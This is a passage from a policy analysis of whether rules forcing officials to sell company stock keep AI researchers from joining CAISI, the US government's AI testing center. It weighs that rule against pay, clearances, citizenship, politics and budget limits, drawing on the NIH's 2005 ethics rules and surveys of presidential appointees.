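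#### What he gave up

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported that Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the job. Ball also has a link to the industry, and discussed his move to Anthropic's rival OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The articles by Mitchell, Goldman and MeriTalk don't mention Burns's shares.

"Gave up" could mean that Burns sold vested shares because of the ethics rules or that he lost unvested shares by resigning. He had been at Anthropic for about 16 months. If his shares were vesting evenly over four years, which is common, he would have owned a third of them by April 2026 and forfeited the rest by leaving. Only the vested third would then be relevant to divestiture.

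Selling before Anthropic's listing could have been expensive for Burns. If he had sold $1 million of stock at the February 2026 valuation of $350 billion, that stock would have been worth up to $3.2 million at the November listing price, or somewhat less given the new shares Anthropic issued in between. He could not have known the listing price in April, although he probably knew that a listing was likely.

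#### What his case can show

If Ball is right and Burns did sell vested shares, his case disproves the most extreme claim, that nobody with valuable stock in a frontier company will sell it to work for the government. The claim that matters is that some people won't, and that could still be true, because one person's acceptance doesn't show how many others refused or would have refused if asked.

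Burns was also taking an unusual job. The director of CAISI can influence how the government tests every frontier model, and a researcher who thinks this testing matters might accept a large financial loss for that influence. An evaluator a few levels down would face the same conflict rules but have much less influence. The size of Burns's holding matters too, because selling a small part of one's wealth is a much weaker sign of willingness to divest than selling most of it.

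Burns's removal may discourage other researchers more than his acceptance encourages them. A government job can end in days, and someone who sold private shares to take it would miss any later growth and might have no way to buy back in. Anyone who sold before their first day would also owe the tax immediately. A researcher deciding whether to follow Burns would have to consider the chance of bearing the full cost of the sale and doing almost none of the work.

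That risk comes from combining divestiture with insecure appointments. Letting recruits keep their shares for the first few months would reduce it, and so would a credible promise that the job will last. Burns's case doesn't show which would matter more to the next candidate.

### Moves in both directions

Paul Christiano's ties to an AI company were less recent when he joined the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. He had led an OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as their developers intend, and left in 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named him the institute's head of AI safety.

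Christiano did have a current tie to Anthropic as a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He stepped down to join the institute. Section 208 covers the interests of an organization that an official serves as a trustee, so keeping the role could have caused a conflict. But Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial stake in the company, and leaving it did not require him to sell shares.

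His case would be much more informative if we knew whether he had kept any financial interest in OpenAI and, if so, what he did with it. The department's announcement covered his career but not his finances. Without that information, his appointment shows that the institute could recruit a leading researcher who had once worked at a frontier company, but not that he gave up anything close to what Theo would. He had also already spent three years at a nonprofit, without a frontier company's pay, so joining the government was a smaller change for him than for someone coming straight from OpenAI.

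Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, moved from government to industry. She stepped down soon after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, which hired several former Biden officials, according to Goldman. People who move in this direction face restrictions on dealing with their former agencies, but they receive company shares instead of having to sell them. Kelly's move is weak evidence about the effect of that difference, because political appointees have an obvious reason to leave when the administration changes.

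### Jacob Coxon and the money he left behind

Some AI researchers will give up company stock for a cause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *Scoop* on his resignation reports that he left after four months, two months before Anthropic employees first receive vested shares, so he left with none. He told the reporter that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

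Coxon could have had some of the stock by waiting two months, but he chose not to. His decision is better evidence than a survey answer because it involved real money. It also suggests that people who work at these companies don't always put their shares first. CAISI would presumably like to recruit people who share his concern about dangerous models, and some of them may be just as willing to accept a financial loss.

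But Coxon's loss came from resigning, and no ethics rule required it. He still has equity in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic. If he took a job at CAISI testing OpenAI's models, he would have to recuse himself, obtain a waiver or sell the equity. His resignation doesn't show which he would choose, or whether having to choose would deter him from applying.

He gave up the money so he could speak freely, and that made his public warning more believable, since nobody could accuse him of promoting stock he was about to receive. A government evaluator gets a similar benefit from selling, because people are more likely to trust a test result from someone with no stake in it. But the evaluator has to work within an agency and may not be free to publish what he finds, so a person who would give up stock to speak freely might not do the same to work for the Commerce Department.

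We also can't tell from his case how much money he was prepared to lose. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so the shares about to vest were probably a small part of what he would have received over several years. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work. They may have been equally sincere, but they had presumably collected their stock by then and so had less to lose by leaving.

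### People who leave no record

The cases of Burns, Christiano and Coxon are known because each did something public. A researcher who looks up the ethics rules, decides not to sell his stock and stays at his company does nothing that anyone would report. He also has little reason to announce his decision, since few people want to be known for choosing their stock over public service. A lack of public refusals would therefore be weak evidence that nobody refuses.

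Successful hires don't show how many people declined. Suppose CAISI approaches suitable people one at a time until one accepts. If half would accept, filling a post takes two approaches on average, and if one in 20 would accept, it takes 20. (In general, the average is 1/*p*, where *p* is the fraction who would accept.) Either way, the public sees only that one researcher has joined CAISI.

Even a full count of refusals would not isolate the effect of divestiture. Suppose 100 researchers could do the job well. Ten would take it if they could keep their shares, but only four if they had to sell. The rule deters six people, and the other 90 would refuse anyway because of pay, location or something else. An agency that sees 96 refusals can't tell which six it would gain by changing the rule unless it knows what each person would have done under different terms.

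CAISI's current staff are also a misleading group to ask about divestiture, since they found the rules tolerable, perhaps because they had few shares or already planned to sell. Most could truthfully say that divestiture had not been a serious obstacle, even if the rule had turned away several times as many people as work there. The center had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI studied it, so losing even six strong candidates would have been a large loss.

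People who stayed at AI companies may not give their real reasons when asked. Some may say they would have had to sell their shares because that is more comfortable than admitting they dislike the administration or find government work dull. Others may hide a financial motive because it sounds selfish. Their answers could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the rule.

The point at which someone drops out determines what evidence remains:

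| What happens | Record it leaves |
|---|---|
| The researcher never considers government work | None |
| The researcher asks about the rules and loses interest | At most, a message to a recruiter or an ethics official |
| The researcher applies and later withdraws | An application, and a reason if the agency asks for one |
| The agency decides that the conflict is too large | Notes from the ethics review or the hiring manager |
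| The researcher declines an offer | An offer, and a reason if the agency asks for one |
| The researcher sells and joins | Ethics records, including any certificate of divestiture |

With little effort, CAISI could learn something about the middle of this table by recording how many people from AI companies it approached, how many asked about their shares, and how many withdrew after hearing the answer. It could publish the totals without naming anyone. The number who withdrew soon after receiving ethics advice would be especially useful, because those who already knew the salary and location were probably reacting to the advice.

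#### Finding the people who never applied

Agency files don't cover people who never made contact, so researchers would have to go to the companies' own staff. A survey experiment would be better than a direct question because nobody would have to say that money was the reason. Researchers would show each person several imaginary government jobs, with the salary, location, length of service and treatment of shares varied at random, and ask which they would accept. If people accepted jobs that let them keep their shares more often than otherwise similar jobs that didn't, the difference would estimate the effect of the rule. Researchers would also need to ask how much vested stock each person had, because the effect should be largest among those with the most. The results would be more reliable for comparing job terms than for predicting how many people would really move, because respondents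 give up nothing by choosing an imaginary job.

Data on actual career moves would avoid that weakness. Researchers also leave AI companies for nonprofits that do work similar to CAISI's, such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. These nonprofits usually pay much less than the companies, and federal divestiture rules don't apply to their staff. If many researchers with company shares moved to such nonprofits and very few moved to CAISI, low pay alone would not explain the difference well. But the comparison could not separate the effect of divestiture from the effects of security clearances, politics or federal hiring delays, which also affect only the government job. A nonprofit's own conflict-of-interest policy could make the comparison even less clear.

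Comparing government teams would remove some of those differences. LawAI reports that the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in a 2024 recruitment drive. Members of a team that mainly helps its own department use AI should have fewer conflicts of interest than CAISI's evaluators, who test the companies' models. If shareholders in those companies were much more common on teams like this than at CAISI, even after accounting for the different skills each team needs, the conflict rules would be a likely reason.

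Anthropic's listing makes another comparison possible. Its staff can sell more of their shares as the lock-up ends in stages, while OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a listing. If people stay out of government because their shares are hard to sell, applications to CAISI from Anthropic should rise relative to those from OpenAI during 2027. Some increase would be likely anyway, because people who can sell their shares are freer to leave for any job. The proportion of departing staff who choose government over universities and nonprofits would be a better measure. But if people are deterred mainly by the growth they expect to miss, being able to sell won't change their minds, so that proportion could stay flat even though divestiture was keeping them away.

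## What happened when other agencies made scientists sell their shares?

The fullest record of a US agency making scientists sell shares comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research. In February 2005, NIH told about 6,000 employees to sell their drug and biotechnology shares, but within seven months it dropped the demand for all but about 200 of them. Many NIH scientists said the new ethics rules would drive people away, yet resignations and retirements that year were at about the usual rate.

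Like CAISI, NIH needs specialists whom industry also wants. But NIH banned paid consulting for industry at the same time as it restricted shares, and researchers later measured mostly the reaction to both rules together.

### The scandal and the two versions of the rule

NIH scientists accepted consulting fees and stock from drug and biotechnology companies with a financial interest in their research, according to *Federal Ethics Rules and Their Impacts on Recruiting and Retaining Federal Science* (Peña, Mineiro and Whelan, 2014). Some of these deals broke existing NIH rules. After press reports, an internal inquiry and congressional hearings, NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, announced much stricter rules on 1 February 2005.

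The new rules banned consulting for industry, which had caused the scandal. They also restricted shares that employees and their families had bought with their own money. About 6,000 senior employees could no longer hold stock in drug or biotechnology companies, according to California Healthline's *Opposition Among NIH Scientists to New Agency Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines Continues*. The Scientist's *Alternative NIH ethics rules* describes those who had to sell as most of the scientists in NIH's own laboratories, all senior officials, and anyone with authority over grants or contracts. Other employees could keep up to $15,000 of such stock, as Raloff reported in *Science News*. Research fellows had to report their shares but would have to sell only those that conflicted with their own work, according to *NIH's new ethics reform stirs up trouble in House*.

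Staff objected immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services, which NIH belongs to, received more than 1,400 comments, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees and another 70 from their relatives. According to the final rule, *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements for Employees* (2005), about 385 comments dealt with the share restrictions and about 365 with the limits on outside work. Critics far outnumbered supporters. Some people accepted that they would have to sell but wanted more time. Others said the government should compensate them for the cost of complying, an argument the department attributed to a misunderstanding of ethics law.

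Those counts are some of the best evidence on how people reacted to the forced sales themselves, because thousands of employees were facing one when they wrote. The share restrictions drew about as many comments as the limits on outside work. But sending a comment takes little effort, and people who didn't mind selling had no reason to write.

The department relaxed its rule on shares. In June it postponed the deadline for staff to report prohibited holdings (*Supplemental Financial Disclosure Requirements for Employees*, 2005), and in August it narrowed the rule itself. The medical news site MDedge reported that about 200 employees with senior decision-making authority and their families had until 30 January 2006 to sell whatever they held above $15,000 in any one affected company. The department changed its consulting rules very little. It made exceptions for work such as guest lectures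 and safety boards for clinical trials, but NIH (2005) announced that the ban on consulting for industry would remain.

| | February 2005 | August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to sell | About 6,000 employees, their spouses and minor children | About 200 senior employees, their spouses and minor children |
| What they could keep | No drug or biotechnology shares, with limited exceptions | Up to $15,000 in each company, and up to $50,000 in funds that specialize in the sector |
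| Other employees | Up to $15,000 of such shares | No fixed limit, but many had to report their holdings |
| Consulting for industry | Banned | Banned |

The August version put most NIH scientists in roughly the same position as Ines would be in at CAISI. They were subject to section 208 and could be individually ordered to sell shares, but they did not face a blanket ban.

### What NIH staff said about the rules

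About 8,000 NIH employees, roughly half the workforce, replied to a survey that the agency published in 2006. Of those, 56% thought the new rules hurt recruitment and 54% thought they hurt retention. Among scientists, the figures were 75% and 72%, according to Peña and colleagues.

The result that made the news was that nearly 40% of the scientists who did hands-on research said they were looking for another job or considering it. Government Executive's *Will NIH Researchers Bolt?* (2006) put the figure for all NIH scientists at 18%. But considering another job can mean very little. California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention* reported that, in the same survey, 81% of NIH's scientists were satisfied with their jobs and almost nine in ten planned to stay for at least another year.

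Many people who disliked the rules also saw the point of them. In the same survey, about 40% of staff found the policies too restrictive, but 60% called them appropriate and 73% thought they had strengthened NIH's credibility with the public.

Darren Zinner and colleagues ran a second survey in late 2008 and early 2009 and published it in *Academic Medicine* in 2010. They received replies from 566 of the 800 eligible senior scientists and administrators at NIH. Almost 80% of respondents found the rules too restrictive, and two-thirds said their job satisfaction had fallen, according to *Tighter ethics rules have reduced industrial relationship of NIH scientists* (2010), a press release about the study. Respondents with current or past ties to industry were the most negative.

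Zinner's team also found that 78% of administrators thought the new rules had hurt recruitment. Administrators are well placed to notice if candidates turn NIH down, but they made up only 11.5% of respondents, or about 65 people. The survey also included very few people who had joined under the new rules, since 95% of respondents had worked at NIH since before 2005, and it included nobody who had already left because of the rules.

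#### How much of this was about shares

Being forced to sell can explain very little of the discontent in these surveys. The consulting ban covered everyone, but by the time NIH published its survey, the general order to sell applied to only about 200 people. Even if all of them replied, they would have been 2.5% of the respondents.

The reasons staff gave also suggest that they objected to the limits on consulting. The Associated Press' *Nearly 40 percent of NIH scientists seeking other jobs* reported that scientists wanted to escape rules that had cut their chances of earning outside income. Peña and colleagues, summarizing NIH's analysis, write that the limits on outside activities had the most influence on staff's opinion of the rules. Losing consulting fees also differs from selling shares, because a scientist who earned $50,000 a year from consulting lost that amount every year he stayed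 at NIH, whereas someone who sold $50,000 of shares still had the $50,000.

So the statement that 40% of NIH researchers thought about leaving because of ethics rules, although accurate, is poor evidence about divestiture.

### What NIH staff did

There is less information about what scientists did, but it is more reassuring than the surveys. Zerhouni said NIH scientists had resigned and retired in 2005 at about the same rate as in the previous several years, according to *Scientists quitting NIH over conflict of interest rules* (2006). His deputy, Raynard Kington, said the agency would respond if its evaluations produced objective evidence of harm to recruitment or retention.

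Other signs of departures are anecdotal. Dutton (2005), in *Stricter Bans on Certain Extracurricular Activities Could Have Impact on Industry*, wrote that recruiters began getting calls within a week of the February announcement. Calling a recruiter takes more effort than answering a survey, but it doesn't show that the caller resigned.

Zerhouni's figure makes it unlikely that a tenth of the 6,000 people covered by the February version of the rule quit over it in 2005. NIH had about 16,000 employees, so those 600 extra departures would have been nearly 4% of the workforce, and he could hardly have called the rate normal. But the figure would miss anyone who spent 2005 looking for a job and left the next year, and by September most of the 6,000 no longer had to sell.

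We can learn almost nothing from the figure about the 200 people who still had to sell after August. If 16 of them would leave in a normal year and the order to sell doubled this to 32, NIH would suffer a serious loss of senior staff. But the 16 extra departures would be only 0.1% of its workforce, too few to notice in the overall rate.

NIH could have looked for such an effect by comparing the 200 with colleagues just below them in rank, who did the same kind of work under the same consulting ban but could keep their shares. If departures had risen only in the senior group, forced sales would have been the likely cause. But if 16 people normally leave each year, chance alone will often change that to 12 or 20, so the comparison would have detected a doubling but probably not a 25% increase.

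Hiring matters more to CAISI than departures do, but Zerhouni's figures did not cover it. NIH planned to survey departed staff and potential recruits about whether the rules had influenced their decisions. The survey of potential recruits would have been closer to the AI case, although it too would have measured what people said they would do.

Zinner's team measured some behavior by asking scientists what they had done before and after the rules. Among those who stayed, the rules reduced ties to industry, as NIH intended. The proportion with such ties fell from about half to a third, and the number who consulted for companies fell by three quarters.

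Although 77% of respondents believed the rules impeded NIH's scientific mission, the rates at which they reported publishing papers and applying for patents did not change significantly. NIH's mission is broader than papers and patents, so the majority could still have been right. But the harm they expected did not appear in either measure, so their predictions about recruitment may also deserve less weight.

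### What ethics officials have seen

In a study for the White House science office, Peña, Mineiro and Whelan looked beyond NIH. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 28 people, including agency lawyers, ethics officials, personnel officers, and current and former federal employees. They found no rigorous study from 2014 or earlier of how ethics rules affect the hiring and retention of federal scientists and engineers. The only surveys were the two at NIH, and most other claims rested on anecdotes.

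In their interviews, ethics officials who regularly handle financial conflicts said that most candidates and employees agree to sell the holding or recuse themselves when an agency identifies a conflict. This counts against the view that scientists generally refuse. But these officials never meet the people who read the rules and don't apply. The finding also combines selling with recusal, and someone who readily agrees to stay out of one small grant decision might have refused to sell $2 million of stock.

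The interviewees named two groups for whom the usual remedies work badly:

- Some senior people from industry, and some very wealthy people, may be unable to sell. The example in the study is stock options that a start-up controls.
- People on temporary assignments, including those under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, may be unwilling to sell large holdings for a post that typically lasts two years.

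None of the interviewees could show that an ethics rule had caused a particular person to decline a job. They pointed out that candidates also dislike federal bureaucracy and can earn more elsewhere.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had similar trouble with its advisory committees, the panels of outside experts that advise it on science. FDA officials and committee members told congressional auditors that it was hard to find qualified people without conflicts, partly because companies hire the same experts to do their research. The auditors replied that the FDA could find more experts without conflicts if it searched harder. CAISI could try that too, but its search would be more difficult because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas medical experts work at hundreds of universities and hospitals.

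Some of the most definite claims that people left government over ethics rules are about limits on later employment. According to one account that Peña and colleagues quote, about three dozen of NASA's most senior executives left within three years around 1990, many of them to escape new rules that limited their next jobs. Those executives were protecting future careers in industry, not avoiding the sale of shares. Studies of "ethics rules" in general don't separate these two motives.

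### Presidential appointees

The largest surveys on joining the government concern presidential appointees, who run departments and agencies. Paul Light of the Brookings Institution and Virginia Thomas of the Heritage Foundation, two Washington think tanks, oversaw two telephone surveys around 2000, one of people who had served as appointees and one of potential appointees.

Light and Thomas (2000), in *The Merit and Reputation of an Administration*, reported on 435 people who had held Senate-confirmed posts between 1984 and 1999. Seventeen percent said the conflict-of-interest review had taken longer than necessary. More complained about the Senate (39%), the financial disclosure and other forms (34%) and the FBI's background investigation (30%). About a third found it difficult to gather the information for the disclosure forms. They were almost evenly split on whether the disclosure and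 conflict rules were reasonable (41% said they were and 37% said they were not).

One former official with fairly small holdings said the financial review was "excruciating" because reviewers at each level had to understand some unusual stock options. Employees of private AI companies hold much more complicated equity, and each reviewer would have to work out what it is worth and when the employee can sell it.

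This survey can show how burdensome the rules were but not how many people they deterred, because everyone in it had accepted a job. Respondents also reported whether the conflict review was slow, not how much money it cost them. An appointee who sold shares within a week might not have complained of delay, even if the shares later tripled in value.

#### People who might serve

Light and Thomas (2001), in *Posts of Honor*, address more directly who stays away. They surveyed 580 leaders who had never been presidential appointees: corporate executives, university presidents, heads of nonprofits, think tank scholars, lobbyists, and state and local officials. The survey asked whether each of five changes would make a full-time appointment more attractive. The table gives the percentage who answered "somewhat" or "much" more attractive, for the whole sample and for four of the six groups.

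| Change | Everyone | Fortune 500 executives | University presidents | Nonprofit heads | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simpler appointment process | 73% | 80% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Better pay | 71% | 57% | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| A right to return to the old job | 67% | 68% | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Easier conflict-of-interest laws | 36% | 53% | 30% | 18% | 62% |
| Easier financial disclosure | 35% | 47% | 33% | 24% | 46% |

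Across the whole sample, half as many respondents wanted easier conflict-of-interest laws as wanted better pay. If AI researchers resembled the average respondent, divestiture would be a smaller problem than pay.

But the average combines groups that answered very differently. Only 18% of nonprofit heads said that easier conflict laws would make a post more attractive, compared with 53% of Fortune 500 executives. Among the executives, conflict laws came within four points of pay, well inside the survey's ten-point margin of error for each group. The executives probably owned far more stock than the nonprofit heads did, and they had less need for a higher government salary. The senior AI researchers who are hardest to recruit resemble the executives in both respects.

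The executives did not feel very strongly about the conflict laws. Only 14% said that easier conflict laws would make an appointment "much" more attractive, compared with 21% for better pay and 34% for a right to return to their old job. When Light and Thomas asked how much the conflict laws would affect them financially, on a scale from 1 (no impact) to 5 (a great deal), a quarter of the executives chose 4 or 5 and 41% chose 1 or 2.

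The lobbyists' figure of 62% is the highest but less relevant. Light and Thomas described the conflict laws to respondents as rules that may require them to sell certain holdings and restrict their work after they leave office. Lobbyists earn their living by contacting officials, so the restrictions on later work would threaten their income even if they owned no shares. Some of the executives may also have been thinking of those restrictions, so 53% is probably too high an estimate of concern about selling.

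The executives who answered may not be typical either. The interviewers drew up a list of 973 executives to get 100 completed interviews. Of the 927 who were eligible, 330 refused, and the interviewers did not reach most of the others before they had their 100.

#### From attitudes to decisions

A fifth of the survey's respondents, 116 people, had been candidates or possible candidates for an appointment, and 47% of those had turned it down or said they would have. Light and Thomas quote twelve explanations from people who said no. The reasons include a daughter starting high school, a low salary in an expensive city, a job less senior than expected, and a confirmation process that threatened the family's privacy. None of the twelve explanations mentions having to sell shares. The quotations are a selection, and few of the candidates were corporate executives, so this is only mild evidence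 that divestiture was rarely the deciding factor.

Light and Thomas also found, using regression analysis, that the best predictors of a favorable view of serving were believing that an appointee can make a difference, regarding the post as an honor, and thinking the appointment process fair. Salary was a much weaker predictor, even though 71% had said that better pay would make a post more attractive. People may agree that a change would make a post more attractive even if it has little effect on their view of serving, and this may also be true of the 36% who wanted easier conflict laws. The report doesn't give the size of these effects or list conflict laws among the factors it tested, and someone who views public service favorably may still turn down a job.

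The survey may understate the problem. Of the people who had never served, 81% thought the disclosure forms would not be difficult, but only 45% of actual appointees had found them not difficult. Light and Thomas conclude that outsiders also underestimate the burden of the conflict laws. If they are right, some people who seemed unconcerned on the telephone would have objected once an ethics lawyer told them what to sell. AI researchers may also underestimate the burden until they have begun to apply.

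### How far the results apply to AI researchers

The NIH case involved much smaller sums. For example, a senior NIH scientist who owned $50,000 of stock in one drug company in 2005 could keep $15,000 under the August rule and had to sell the other $35,000. If the shares then doubled in two years while her replacement funds returned 7% a year, the sale would have cost her about $30,000 before tax. On the same assumptions, selling his $4 million of stock would cost Theo $3.42 million, more than 100 times as much. The normal departure rate at NIH suggests that losses of a few tens of thousands of dollars do not make scientists quit in large numbers, but it doesn't show how they would respond to losses in the millions.

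NIH's senior staff could also keep some stake in their industry, because the rule let them hold up to $50,000 in funds that specialize in it. Someone who had to sell $50,000 of drug stocks could replace all of it with such funds, but Theo could replace only about 1% of his holding.

Theo's expectations would also differ from hers. An NIH scientist who bought drug shares was usually an outside investor, whereas Theo helped build the product and has seen his shares rise several times over. No one at NIH or among the appointees was asked to give up a holding with that recent history, so these surveys can't show how strongly people would resist giving one up.

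Keeping employees is also different from attracting them. To escape the rules, the NIH scientists would have had to give up their laboratories, colleagues and federal pensions. Most people in that position stay and complain. An AI researcher at a private company can avoid the rules by staying in their current job. A burden too small to push scientists out of NIH could therefore still stop researchers from joining CAISI, so the departure figures are a weak guide to recruitment even where the sums are similar.

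The Fortune 500 executives are the closest match to AI researchers in wealth, and their answers suggest that people who own more stock worry more about conflict laws. That trend probably continues among AI researchers with much larger holdings, but the answers don't show how much more they would worry. The executives were considering the most prestigious jobs in government, with an invitation from a president they admired, and most were over 50. A researcher in his thirties considering a job as an evaluator would get much less honor and influence for the same loss, but he would have more years to earn the money back.

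The interviews by Peña and colleagues are the most useful for separating people who won't sell from people who can't. They found that most candidates agree to sell or recuse, but most holdings were easy to sell at the time, and they list start-up equity as an exception. OpenAI's staff still fall within that exception, while Anthropic's will gradually leave it as their lock-up ends during 2027. CAISI can then ask them to sell on the same terms as an NIH scientist with drug stocks, and those who refuse will be doing so because of the money.

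## Do pay, clearances and politics explain the shortage better?

A researcher who turns CAISI down over money may object to the salary rather than to selling his shares. He may also dislike the long wait for a start date or doubt that the job will last. If he is not a US citizen, he probably can't be hired. These obstacles would leave the center short of experts even if every recruit could keep his stock, and together they probably explain more of the shortage than divestiture does. But divestiture affects different people, and low pay matters least to the researchers with the most shares.

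### The pay gap

Most federal technical staff are paid on the General Schedule, which capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. Bonuses can add up to 25% of salary, or 50% if the government's personnel office approves, but salary and bonuses together may not exceed $250,600. The personnel office can lift that ceiling for posts it considers critical. Temporary experts and consultants can be paid at most about $163,000 a year, according to LawAI.

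By comparison, Mahmood puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that total compensation at AI companies is often twice the pay ceiling for most government workers for new PhDs, and at least five times the ceiling for senior researchers. At the 2025 ceiling, those multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000 a year. Two years in government at the ceiling would therefore cost the new PhD about $390,000 and the senior researcher about $1.6 million.

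Total compensation includes the stock a company grants its staff each year, so part of this "pay gap" is equity. However, a researcher loses this equity by resigning, not by divesting.

Whether the pay cut or the sale costs a researcher more depends on how much stock he has. Suppose his vested shares are worth *S* and he gives up *L* in pay, including new stock, over two years. If he sells the shares and earns 7% a year on the proceeds, the sale costs him *S*(1 + *g*) − 1.145*S*, where *g* is the growth in the share price over the two years. The sale costs him more than the pay cut only if *g* is greater than 14.5% + *L*/*S*.

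| Researcher | Vested shares | Pay lost over two years | Share price rise at which the sale costs more than the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD after a year at a company | $100,000 | $390,000 | About 400% |
| Theo | $4 million | $2.4 million | About 74% |
| Someone with the average Anthropic holding, all vested | $44 million | $2.4 million | About 20% |

The pay cut will almost certainly cost the new PhD more than the sale. For the person with $44 million, the sale costs more if the stock grows even fairly modestly. Theo could reasonably worry about either. AI companies have grown quickly, so many of their researchers probably haven't held stock for long and are closer to the first row, but the experienced people CAISI would most like to hire are closer to the last.

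Mahmood writes that experts from industry often hesitate because they would have to give up their income and sell most of their equity. He doesn't estimate how much each factor matters or cite a survey of these experts. The Federation of American Scientists describes the pay gap first, then treats equity as a further complication for some top researchers. Both want the government to hire more AI experts, so they would have good reason to stress divestiture if they thought it was the main obstacle, but both give more space to pay.

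### Hiring times, clearances and citizenship

LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret security clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance, which can save several months, but others restrict interim holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. Some agencies also show almost no tolerance for past drug use, which may discourage applicants from Silicon Valley.

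These delays cost an employed researcher surprisingly little money. He can stay at his company until the start date, drawing his salary while more of his shares vest. The greater danger for CAISI is that he changes his mind. If 5% of the remaining candidates dropped out each month, the center would lose about a quarter of them in six months and nearly half in a year. (The 5% is only an illustration, since LawAI gives no drop-out rate.)

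Clearance delays may affect CAISI less than the emergency teams that LawAI studied. The Federation of American Scientists points out that much of model evaluation doesn't require classified information. Evaluators may need clearances for some tasks, such as checking whether a model could reveal particular secrets. An agency could start a new hire on other work while she waits for a clearance, provided that the post doesn't require one from the first day.

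The government's personnel office has already removed some of the hiring delay by letting agencies skip most of the usual competitive procedures for technical AI jobs through 2028. Mahmood concludes that choosing among candidates is now easier than attracting good ones.

Citizenship rules, by contrast, exclude people who would gladly accept a government job. Only US citizens can get a security clearance, and an executive order reserves most career civil service jobs for citizens and nationals, with few exceptions. According to LawAI, most PhD-level AI talent in the United States is foreign-born. Some of these people have become citizens, but the rules probably still exclude a large number.

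If half of the researchers who could do the job are not citizens, admitting them would double the number of candidates and, other things being equal, the number who accept. Changing the divestiture rules would do as much only if half of the citizens who would otherwise take the job refuse solely because they won't sell their shares. That is possible among people with very large holdings but unlikely among AI researchers in general.

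### Freedom to publish

Pay isn't decisive for every researcher. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite much lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. Companies often keep their results secret, so a government laboratory that let its staff publish could attract some of the same people.

But a university also lets researchers keep their shares, and CAISI might not. People who leave a company for a university rather than the government may care about publishing, their shares or both, so we can't tell from these moves which matters more.

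CAISI has lost much of its appeal to people who want to publish. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and ABC News reported in November that it still wasn't publishing its research. Evaluators also use publications to show future employers what they have done, so two years of unpublished work could harm their careers as well as being less satisfying.

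### Politics and job security

The center's staff nearly lost their jobs in early 2025. On the first day of the Trump administration, the personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who have much weaker job protection than other civil servants. Probation usually covers an employee's first year and can also apply to people who have changed agencies. Almost everyone at the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

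On 19 February, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the center's parent agency. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the cuts might be fatal to the institute. The personnel office revised its memo to say it was not directing agencies to fire probationary staff, and by early March the Foundation for American Innovation reported that the threat had passed.

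The center survived, but anyone considering a job there had learned that new recruits would be the easiest to dismiss. A researcher coming from a company would be on probation just after selling his shares and forfeiting his unvested ones.

The leadership became less stable the next year. Collin Burns lost the director's job within days in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In November the center still had no permanent leader, and ABC News reported that people had left.

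It was also unclear who was in charge. In October Reuters cited a report that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had six months earlier invited two White House officials to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the White House. Some people outside government hope this will bring the center more prominence and money, while others fear officials will alter or suppress its findings to please the AI industry. Evaluators who want independence might leave because of the change, though it might appeal to those who want influence.

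Long hiring times make this instability worse for recruits. Someone who accepted a post in late April, soon after Fall was selected, could have waited three months to start, only to find that Fall had resigned.

Politics can explain why people leave, which divestiture largely can't. Officials sell their shares around the time they join, so existing staff have either already sold theirs or never had any that mattered. They may still regret being unable to own AI stock, and may regret it more as the share price rises. But a sudden increase in departures after a change of leadership would point to politics. ABC News gives no number or dates for the departures, so it isn't possible to tell whether this happened.

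### A shortage of people or of posts?

The center may also be small because it can't afford more people. Its budget is $10 million a year. If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, a staff of 20 would cost $6 million, leaving $4 million for computing, travel and everything else. A staff of 33 would use up almost the whole budget.

LawAI counted slightly more than 20 staff at CAISI in November 2025, close to the number its budget would support. CAISI could have hired only a few more people that month, however many excellent researchers were willing to sell all their shares and join. Its size is therefore poor evidence that people refuse to work there. Better evidence would be how long its vacancies stay open and how often its first-choice candidates turn it down.

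Divestiture can still matter to a center with few posts, because it needs each recruit to be very good. If the people with the most experience of frontier models are also the least willing to sell their holdings, the rule could lower the quality of the team even when every post is filled, and this would not show up in staff numbers.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its own testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. It does similar work to CAISI and competes for many of the same people, but it has grown much larger. The institute's August 2025 job advert, *Research Director* (2025), mentions a technical team of 100. By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advert for one of its two leaders.

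| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Slightly over 20 (November 2025) | About 200 (June 2026) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million |
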